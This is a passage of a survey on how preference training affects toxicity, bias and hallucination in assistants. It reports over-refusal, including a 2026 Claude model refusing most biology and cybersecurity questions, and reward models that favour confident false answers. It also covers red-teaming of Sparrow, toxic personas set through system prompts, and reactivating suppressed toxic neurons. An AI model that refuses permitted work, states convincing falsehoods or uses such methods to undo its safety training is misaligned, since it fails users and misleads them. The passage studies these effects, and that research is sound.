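Anthropic next tried to keep the assistant harmless without making it evasive. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an AI model makes the judgements about harm, guided by about ten written principles.

An assistant trained only for helpfulness first answers prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its answer under one of the principles and rewrite it, and repeat this several times with different principles. In one example, the assistant first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then revises its answer to say that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers then fine-tune a base model on the final revisions.

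In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI model chooses the better answer in each pair according to a principle. These choices replace the human harmlessness labels. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and human helpfulness labels, then run reinforcement learning as before.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human harm labels. The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the people who supplied the original human labels had rewarded evasion. The constitutional assistants were also the only ones trained on revised answers. The result therefore shows that AI judgements can replace human ones for this purpose, but not that they are more accurate.

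The reinforcement learning stage improved on fine-tuning with the revisions alone, so the reward model contributed. But the crowdworkers' comparisons produced relative scores, which don't measure how often each assistant wrote toxic text.

### Llama 2 and GPT-4

Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat assistants. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe more than 1.4 million comparisons, some about helpfulness and some about safety. For the safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of these comparisons, so even the preferred answer was one Meta didn't want.

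Let $R_h$ be the helpfulness score and $R_s$ the safety score, which ran from 0 to 1. The combined reward was

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ carries a risk tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15, \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With this rule, high helpfulness couldn't make up for a very low safety score, as it could with a single reward model. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer that passed the threshold earned its full helpfulness score unless the prompt had a risk tag.

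Separating the two models seems to have benefited helpfulness more than safety. When annotators strongly preferred one response in a safety comparison, the safety model matched their choice 94% of the time and the helpfulness model 90%. When they strongly preferred one in a helpfulness comparison, the helpfulness model matched their choice 81% of the time and the safety model only 65%. The helpfulness model's training data included some safety data, which helps to explain why it did well on both.

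As a precaution against hallucination, Touvron and colleagues built each reward model from a version of the chat model, so that it would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the chat model could fail to detect invented facts and reward them.

On ToxiGen, a benchmark with prompts about minority groups, the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the chat model 0.01%. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 50.2% to 64.1%. These gains cannot be credited to the reward models alone, because the chat model had also learned from 27,540 examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of which politely refused a user's request to be insulted. Meta had deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly because it expected safety training to need fewer examples that way, so the base model's toxicity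 had plenty of room to fall.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to hallucinate less. It collected comparisons for ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as not factual. It also had GPT-4 list the made-up content in its own replies and rewrite those replies, then used each original and its correction as a comparison for the reward model. On internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. It was also about a ninth as likely as GPT-3.5 to write toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts.

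Much else changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data, computing budget and training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of either improvement came from the reward model. The TruthfulQA results are a better clue, because GPT-4's base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 and most of the improvement appeared after post-training.

### WebGPT: answers with references

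A labeler who can't tell whether a claim is true may reward a confident falsehood. Before developers automated fact-checking, three projects addressed this problem by showing people the evidence next to the answer.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web with Bing, quote passages from the pages it found and write an answer with references. People demonstrated the task about 6,000 times for SFT. Labelers then made about 21,500 comparisons between answers, which were shown with their quoted passages. They could rate how trustworthy the sources were and mark how well each claim was supported, but didn't have to do their own research. The instructions told them to consider unsupported information before considering whether the answer addressed the question.

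Two results isolate what the reward stage added to the largest SFT model. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, labelers preferred its choice to the SFT model's ordinary answer 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. Careful tuning of the SFT model had already closed much of the gap between it and the reinforcement learning model.

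The figures also allow a rough version of the test that the OpenAI summarisation team could not afford, in which people spend the same number of hours writing examples for SFT. A comparison took about 10 minutes and a demonstration about 15. The 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model therefore took as long as 10,700 extra demonstrations would have, enough to make the SFT dataset 2.7 times as large. Doubling the demonstrations raised the average reward by about 0.13, so the extra ones would have added

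$$0.13 \times \log_2 2.7 \approx 0.19, \qquad \sigma(0.19) \approx 0.55.$$

A model trained on all those demonstrations would thus win about 55% of comparisons with the original SFT model. This is close to what reinforcement learning achieved, but well short of the 68% from best-of-64 sampling, which must generate 64 answers to every question.

These percentages measure overall preference, not truth. Nakano and colleagues didn't measure hallucination directly because labelers found subtle cases hard to spot. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, better than GPT-3 with either of two prompts. About 3% of WebGPT's answers were empty because of how the team shortened them, and these counted as true. The comparison with GPT-3 covers the whole pipeline, including web search, so we can't tell from it what the reward model contributed.

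### GopherCite: one quote per answer

DeepMind's GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), made the evidence quicker to check by giving each answer with a single quotation from a page found through Google. Its output was constrained so that the quotation was always word for word. Raters were shown two answers to a question, each with its quotation. They judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, then chose the answer they preferred. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 such pairs and received the same quotations, but not the full pages.

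The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The short questions came from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and the long ones from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

| Method | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
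| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (long) | 75% | 67% |

This is the clearest evidence from the three projects that a reward model can improve support for factual claims. The first and third rows use the same SFT model and differ only in that the reward model picks from 64 answers. The gains of 30 and 22 percentage points are much larger than the margins of error of about 7 points on each figure. Reinforcement learning gained less, and on short questions it didn't improve on best-of-64 sampling with the SFT model. Menick and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied, leaving fewer good alternatives to choose from.

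The reward model also helped decide when the system should abstain. The researchers set a minimum score and replaced any answer below it with "I don't know". When the system declined 30% of the short questions, about 90% of its remaining answers were plausible and supported. Out of 100 short questions, this would reduce the bad answers from 20 to 7 and the good ones from 80 to 63. For long questions, the bad answers would fall from 33 to 14 and the good ones from 67 to 56. The reward model's score was a better guide to which questions to decline than the language model's own probability for its answer.

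An answer supported by a source could still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative, compared with 21% for the original model without search. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues pointed out that the answer-and-quote format encourages such mistakes, because few pages state that an energy drink doesn't make people grow wings.

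WebGPT did much better on the same benchmark. Nakano and colleagues credited its tendency to choose reliable sources. They had told their labelers to consider reliability, whereas GopherCite used whatever pages the search returned. The two systems also used different language models and search methods, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### Sparrow: evidence and rules together

DeepMind then used both evidence and feedback on harm to train a chat assistant called Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed raters four possible replies at a time, two of them with a passage from a web page. Raters said whether each reply was plausible and whether the passage, if there was one, supported it, then chose the best reply. In a separate task, they tried to make the assistant break one rule, such as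 a ban on threats, and recorded whether it did. One kind of reward model predicted raters' preferences, and another predicted violations of 23 rules.

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. This version of Sparrow combined reinforcement learning with best-of-8 sampling. An SFT model with best-of-8 sampling reached 76%, so reinforcement learning added little or nothing on this measure. Selection by the reward models made a larger difference, since the SFT model scored only 57% without it.

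This last comparison is unusually informative because the SFT model had already learned from the same kind of human judgements. It was trained on replies that raters preferred and on conversations that broke no rules, yet the reward models still added 19 points. But best-of-8 sampling barely helped a model that relied on a prompt alone, raising its share from 70% to 71%. Each figure counts only replies that came with evidence, so the models were not answering exactly the same questions.

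To check whether Sparrow's answers were correct, the researchers looked up the claims in 100 ordinary conversations. They judged about 80% of the answers true or mostly true, and warned that a user looking for errors could easily find them.

For harm, the best evidence comes from comparing versions of Sparrow trained with different rewards. Training on preferences alone made replies more popular but increased rule-breaking, much as Anthropic's helpful-only models had been easier to exploit. Adding the rule reward and adding hostile conversations to the training prompts each reduced violations, and doing both reduced them most. Raters who tried to make the final system break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

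Asking raters about specific rules also produced better labels than asking about harm in general. Agreement between raters was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for general harm, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A classifier that considered each rule separately also detected violations better than one that made a single overall judgement, when both were trained on the same conversations.

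The 8% figure is an average, and training did not reduce violations of some of the rules closest to toxicity, those against insults, stereotypes and microaggressions. Nor did it reduce violations of the rules against medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues thought one reason was that they had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being.

Reinforcement learning also made one form of bias worse. The team asked Sparrow questions without giving it enough information to answer them, such as which of two people had done something. The correct reply was "I don't know". On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the stereotype, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Much of the increase seems to have come from the model abstaining less often and tending to guess in line with the stereotype.

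## 2023 to 2026: does preference training reduce toxicity?

Outside researchers have isolated the effect of preference training better than the companies that built assistants, by adding one stage of training at a time to an open model and measuring toxicity after each. The effect depends mainly on which preferences the model is trained on. Training on pairs of responses chosen to contrast in toxicity cuts toxicity scores by about half or more, while training on people's general preferences barely changes them.

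### General preferences barely changed toxicity

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) is the most direct test of ordinary preference data. Li and colleagues started with the base versions of Meta's Llama-7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. They first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to each model, using the preferred replies. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model by proximal policy optimization (PPO) against a reward model, and another by direct preference optimization (DPO). The reward model gave the higher score to the reply people preferred in 69% of the comparisons it had not seen in training.

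The toxicity test used about 1,200 of the hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and another 1,200 non-toxic ones. Each model generated five continuations per prompt, and the highest Perspective API score among the five was recorded. Other tests covered stereotypes, moral judgement and truthfulness.

| Test | Change from the base model | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the worst continuation | No clear change | SFT raised it slightly, then PPO or DPO lowered it |
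| Agreement with stereotypes | From under 40% to over 80% | Mostly SFT |
| Failure to recognise wrongdoing | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down by a quarter on average | Mostly SFT |

The toxicity result was much the same for both sets of prompts, and it changed little whether the instructions asked the model to follow human morals or to be rude. The preference stage reduced toxicity from its level after SFT, but only by about as much as SFT had added.

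Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju attributed the rise in stereotyping to sycophancy, since people who want a helpful assistant may reward one that agrees with them. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to say "yes" more often, whatever the question. The stereotype test presented 1,152 prejudiced statements and counted how often the model said "yes" when asked if it agreed. The wrongdoing test described 983 immoral acts and asked if each was wrong, so "yes" was always the right answer. Saying "yes" more often would worsen results on the first test and improve them on the second, and both changes occurred. Neither result is therefore strong evidence that the models' attitudes changed.

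On TruthfulQA, the models had to repeat the correct answer from a list of four or five. Accuracy fell for all four models under both methods. The researchers expected larger models to behave similarly, but they tested none above 7 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues had found that RLHF improved their larger models' scores on a multiple-choice version of the same benchmark. SFT caused most of the drop, so the result is also weak evidence against reward models in particular.

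The comparisons themselves help to explain why toxicity hardly moved. Perspective API rated 5.7% of the preferred replies as toxic and 8.6% of the rejected ones. Picking a reply from each pair at random would give a toxic one 7.15% of the time, so the labelers' choices cut the rate by only a fifth. At most 14.3% of the pairs can have contained one toxic and one non-toxic reply, which means that at least 85% of the labels carried no information about toxicity by this measure. If no pair contained two toxic replies, the labelers chose the non-toxic reply in

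$$\frac{8.6}{5.7 + 8.6} \approx 60\%$$

of the mixed pairs. Hard optimisation can amplify a weak preference like this, but only if the reward model has learned it. SFT, meanwhile, trained the models to imitate all the preferred replies, including the toxic ones, which is how the researchers explained the slight rise at that stage.

A much broader survey found a similar pattern. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, gave 62 models the opening halves of web documents in 17 languages. Base models had the highest average toxicity score, 0.281. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions and models with preference training both scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower, and the two groups differed by only 0.02 standard deviations.

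The groups contained different models, so this doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. A better-controlled part of the survey compared models trained on the same preference data with different methods, including PPO and DPO. Their average toxicity differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Jain and colleagues suggested that the choice of method may matter less than the choice of data.

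### Pairs chosen for toxicity

Preference training works much better when every pair contrasts toxic with non-toxic text. Lee, Bai and colleagues built 24,576 such pairs for *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) without asking anyone for a preference. They prompted GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, with sentences from Wikipedia and generated a normal and a toxic continuation of each. To produce the toxic ones, they steered the model with PPLM, a method Gehman and colleagues had tested for reducing toxicity.

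DPO stopped improving the model after about 6,000 of these pairs. On the 1,199 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) then used the same pairs to train four chat models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. DPO on the pairs made all four less toxic, but SFT on only the non-toxic continuations made the models more toxic. SFT on 95,000 non-toxic comments from news websites also made the models more toxic, although Gehman and colleagues had reduced GPT-2's toxicity by training it further on non-toxic text.

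The DPO loss helps to explain the difference. For a non-toxic continuation $y_c$ and a toxic one $y_r$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\rho(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\rho(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the non-toxic continuation lowers the loss only to 0.66. Making the toxic continuation a thousand times less likely as well lowers it to 0.38. That sounds drastic, but for a 20-token continuation it takes only a 29% fall in the probability of each token. SFT gives no credit for that second change, because its loss never includes the toxic text.

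One likely reason SFT made toxicity worse is that GPT-2 had written the non-toxic continuations. SFT therefore trained modern chat models to imitate an old base model, which may have undone some of their earlier safety training. Two annotators who read the results found the most explicit slurs in the SFT models' output. The DPO models often treated an abusive opening as a quotation in a news story, and one attributed a string of insults to a Canadian family.

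The experiment is good evidence that learning from rejected examples can reduce toxicity where imitating good ones fails. The training used neither human preferences nor a separate reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether either one reduces toxicity.

Researchers still study toxicity by training models with toxicity classifiers. *RL-IF* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, describes its task as "RLHF-style", but the reward for its model, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo from 2021, comes from a toxicity classifier. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) also uses PPO against a toxicity detector, and measures success with a second, independent classifier, which makes it less likely that the model is only exploiting one detector's mistakes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses DPO on pairs ranked by a classifier or by probes that read the model's internal activations.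 The researchers didn't expect the probes to do better, because toxicity is easy to detect in the text itself.

Because toxicity is easy to detect, the case for human comparisons is weaker when toxicity is the only target. Preference training also may not be the best way to use a classifier's scores. In *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a supervised method that stated the desired level of toxicity in words reduced toxic output more than DPO on the pairs with the largest differences in toxicity or SFT on the least toxic quarter of the data.

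### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee and colleagues also looked inside GPT-2 to see how DPO had made it less toxic. They concentrated on the feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal representation. For an input vector $x$, such a layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where $\sigma$ here is the layer's activation function. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the representation in proportion to that response. Adding a value vector makes some words more likely to come next.

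To find the neurons involved in toxicity, the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal representations with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors that were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these promoted swearwords or insults, and subtracting just one during generation lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

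DPO barely changed these vectors. The cosine similarity between each part of the model before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons responded less because tiny changes across many earlier layers added up and shifted the representation away from the region where those neurons respond. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the neurons responded again and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. The model had kept its ability to write toxic text, and DPO had taught it to avoid using it.

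*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), a follow-up by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee from the first study, showed that reduced activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the improvement. The researchers used DPO to train four models on the same kind of pairs, then set selected neurons in each original model to their average activation after DPO. If those neurons were responsible for the improvement, this should have reproduced it. The table shows average toxicity scores from Detoxify, a different classifier.

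| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons reset | Original with four larger groups reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Resetting the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 2.5% in Gemma. Resetting the larger groups, which also included neurons that push the model away from toxic text, reproduced most or all of the effect, though it still fell slightly short of DPO in Llama and Gemma. Just over half of all the neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the rest moved towards it, leaving a net reduction.

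The two studies are compatible, because a few strongly toxic neurons can be enough to make a model abusive again even if suppressing them was only a small part of how training made it polite. Such suppression may be one reason safety training can be fragile. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) names RLHF as one of the main tools for preventing harmful output, but still treats this fragility as an unsolved problem.

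### English training and other languages

Most preference data is in English. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, asked whether training on English alone would make models less toxic in other languages. They applied DPO to six multilingual or mainly English base models, using Lee and colleagues' pairs, and tested them on translated and locally written prompts in 17 languages. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and the perplexity of the continuations, measured with another model.

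| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

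The reductions were probably smaller in the larger models because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of those models' parameters to save memory, whereas they retrained the two smallest models in full.

The training carries over because the models use some of the same neurons for toxic text in different languages. In mGPT, the team identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words and responded to toxic English prompts. Many of them promoted words with related meanings in several languages. Suppressing only these 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO made the same neurons respond less in every language.

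Transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's training data. The researchers found that toxicity tended to fall more in languages where mGPT represents translated sentences more like the English originals (a correlation of 0.73). Neplenbroek and colleagues couldn't reproduce that relationship in most of their models. In some of them, the amount of web text in a language was a better predictor.

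They also found problems that a toxicity score can miss. After English DPO, Llama 3.1 Instruct was more likely to answer a prompt in the wrong language. In one example, a toxic German continuation became a harmless one that was no longer in German. The two Aya models kept to the right language but wrote less fluently. Switching languages can't explain the whole drop in toxicity, because the team counted only text in the prompt's language, but an English reply is still a poor result for a German speaker. They recommended training in the language that people will use.

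The toxicity of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial product, also varied by language. Jain and colleagues found that its average toxicity was 0.197 in the languages with the most training text available and 0.216 in those with the least. Toxicity was again among the highest in Hindi and Czech.

### Toxicity on request

A chatbot's toxicity score under its default settings may not predict what it writes when a developer assigns it a persona. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 90 personas through the system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. The personas included politicians, dictators, athletes, people with common names, and descriptions such as "a good person". The researchers asked each persona to comment on countries, religions, professions and other subjects, usually to say something bad about them.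 They also had each persona continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Persona | Toxicity of comments | Share of requests for toxic comments answered | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |

The scores for comments use the most toxic of five attempts and count only the requests that ChatGPT answered. A persona could therefore do harm both by making ChatGPT more willing to answer and by making its answers more abusive. The comments also targeted some groups far more than others. Some races received about three times as much toxicity as others, whatever the persona.

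A developer who asks for a bad person's opinion, and then asks that person for something nasty, arguably wants offensive text. The last column partly supports this. On prompts that didn't ask for abuse, dictators scored only 0.16, and only characters described as bad, nasty or terrible scored high. InstructGPT similarly followed instructions to be offensive more readily than GPT-3 did. But users of a product built on ChatGPT may not know what its system prompt contains, so they can receive abuse they never requested.

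Deshpande and colleagues showed that ChatGPT's low default toxicity score depended on the role it was playing. They didn't test a base or SFT version of the model, so their results don't show whether RLHF had made these personas more or less toxic. Developers still look for related weaknesses. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

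### Prejudice without rude words

A model can also discriminate without writing anything that a toxicity classifier would flag. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message spoken in two dialects. They gave language models short texts in African American English and in standardised American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and asked what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race. The results were broadly consistent whether the paired texts had the same meaning or were ordinary texts on different subjects.

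The team tested 12 versions of five models and compared the models' top adjectives with those that Americans had chosen in studies of racial stereotypes since 1933. GPT-4's top five for African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the team asked about African Americans by name, its top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models' associations with the dialect were more negative on average than the human stereotypes in any of those studies.

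These associations also affected the models' decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. The researchers found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against all departures from standard grammar adequately explained the results.

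Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback had taught models to hide their racism superficially without removing it. There is strong evidence that the prejudice survived human feedback. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with it, the top five adjectives for African Americans were all positive, while the top five for speakers of African American English were all negative. The adjectives alone are weaker evidence that feedback widened the gap between how models describe African Americans and how they describe speakers of the dialect, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ from the older models in size and training text. RoBERTa and T5, which had no human feedback, already described African Americans more favourably than people had in any of the studies, but described speakers of the dialect harshly.

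This prejudice may survive preference training because of how developers collect comparisons. A labeler sees two replies to the same prompt and can reject an openly racist one. But a reply that reflects dialect prejudice might look reasonable by itself. To notice the prejudice, the labeler would have to compare replies to two prompts, one in each dialect, and standard preference data contains no such comparison. According to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of the researchers, thought that developers had either ignored the problem or not known about it.

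The study appeared in Nature in August 2024 as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Sharese King, another of the researchers, said in the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* that "we don't have a solution yet". The models it tested are now old, so we can't infer from it how strong the prejudice is in current ones. It does show that a model can have a low toxicity score and still treat people unfairly because of how they write.

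### Refusals and today's models

A model that refuses every request writes no toxic text, so a model can lower its toxicity score by becoming less useful. Anthropic's first RLHF assistants showed this problem in 2022, when the reward for harmlessness made them evasive. Developers now measure how often a model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal) as well as how it responds to harmful ones.

Recent models can become better at handling harmful requests without refusing more legitimate ones, but they don't always. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to a high share of harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In cybersecurity-related coding tasks, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

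Independent testers ran into many refusals from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, checkable jobs. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, found that it refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Typical users seem to have met far fewer refusals. According to Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions never switched to Claude Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when a safety filter blocks Fable. Benchmarks with many technical questions would trigger those filters more often than everyday conversations do.

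Filters like these make it harder to credit a reward model for lower toxicity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with classifiers added to Fable. If Fable refuses a request that Mythos answers, the cause is probably a classifier, since both products went through the same preference training. Prompts also affect behavior. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions in the system prompt from Anthropic's website.

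It is hard to say how often today's leading models write toxic text. GPT-4's rate of 0.73% on RealToxicityPrompts dates from 2023, and the safety results that developers now emphasise measure harmful responses, which need not be toxic. Even a current figure on that benchmark would measure the whole product, including its filters and system prompt, so it wouldn't show what the reward model had contributed.

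## 2023 to 2026: does preference training reduce hallucination?

Labelers can recognise an offensive reply just by reading it, but they can easily miss a false one, so preference training could reduce or increase hallucination. Experiments since 2023 have found both results, but more have shown models becoming more confident, agreeable or persuasive than have shown them becoming more accurate.

### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

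The best-known case for expecting an improvement comes from OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, Schulman compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts that it acquires in pretraining. Suppose that the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) include the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the answer "Solo". The example trains a model that already has this fact to state what it knows, but it trains a model that lacks the fact to guess, even though the answer is true.

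The people who write the examples can't tell which facts the model has learned, so they can't avoid the problem by choosing better questions. Schulman expected the problem to be worse for small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has learned many facts that a small model hasn't.

Reinforcement learning differs because the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that, because guesses are usually wrong, a model scores higher in the long run if it answers from knowledge and otherwise abstains. In Schulman's plan, SFT first shows the model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning then teaches it when to do so. SFT has to come first because reinforcement learning can't reward the model for saying "I don't know" if it never says it.

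Experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) support the claim about imitation. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, they found that a model's invented answer to an unfamiliar question tends to resemble the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. When they changed those answers to "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. They also describe a second method, reinforcement learning with a reward that ranks uncertain answers above wrong ones.

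Goldberg claimed that developers must use reinforcement learning to get truthful answers. The relabelling result counts against this, because a model learned from supervised examples alone when to abstain. But researchers first had to identify which questions were unfamiliar to it.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT had hallucinated more than OpenAI's SFT model. OpenAI measured this only on closed-domain tasks, whereas Schulman's argument is about questions a model must answer from memory, so the InstructGPT figures neither refute nor support it. Another reader argued that fine-tuning all of a model's weights would add the missing fact. Goldberg had already accepted that memorising one answer does no harm. But developers want fine-tuning to carry over to new questions, and in this case the model would learn to answer them whether or not it knows the answer.

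### What the argument assumes about the reward

Everything depends on made-up answers scoring badly. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. Suppose these are 1, 0 and $-c$. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - c(1 - p)$$

by answering, which beats abstaining only if $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With $c = 0$, it should always answer, however poor its chances. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on joint work with researchers at OpenAI, argues that post-training encourages hallucination in just this way, by penalising "I don't know" as much as an error.

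Nobody sets these numbers when the reward comes from human comparisons. Schulman pointed out that a ranking shows which of two answers is better but not how much better. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently labelers choose one answer over the other. If only a third of labelers notice an error that could hurt someone, it may therefore lower an answer's score less than a clumsy sentence that they all notice.

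Schulman also acknowledged that labelers often lack the information to check a claim, and that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are harder to check because they usually mix true and false statements; for example, a program may have one mistake in 100 lines.

### An invented example of labelers missing errors

The numbers in this example are invented. Labelers compare a detailed false answer with an honest "I don't know". If they miss the error, they choose the false answer 80% of the time, because it looks more useful. If they catch the error, they still choose it 10% of the time. When they catch a share $d$ of errors, the false answer wins with probability

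$$0.8(1-d) + 0.1d = 0.8 - 0.7d.$$

If labelers catch 30% of errors, they prefer the false answer in 59% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the false answer $\ln(0.59/0.41) \approx 0.364$ higher than the other. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1. The optimal policy then gives the false answer $e^{0.364/0.1} \approx 38$ times as often as the other.

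| Errors that labelers catch | Comparisons the false answer wins | Reward gap | Odds under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.99 | 21,000 to 1 for the false answer |
| 30% | 59% | 0.36 | 38 to 1 for the false answer |
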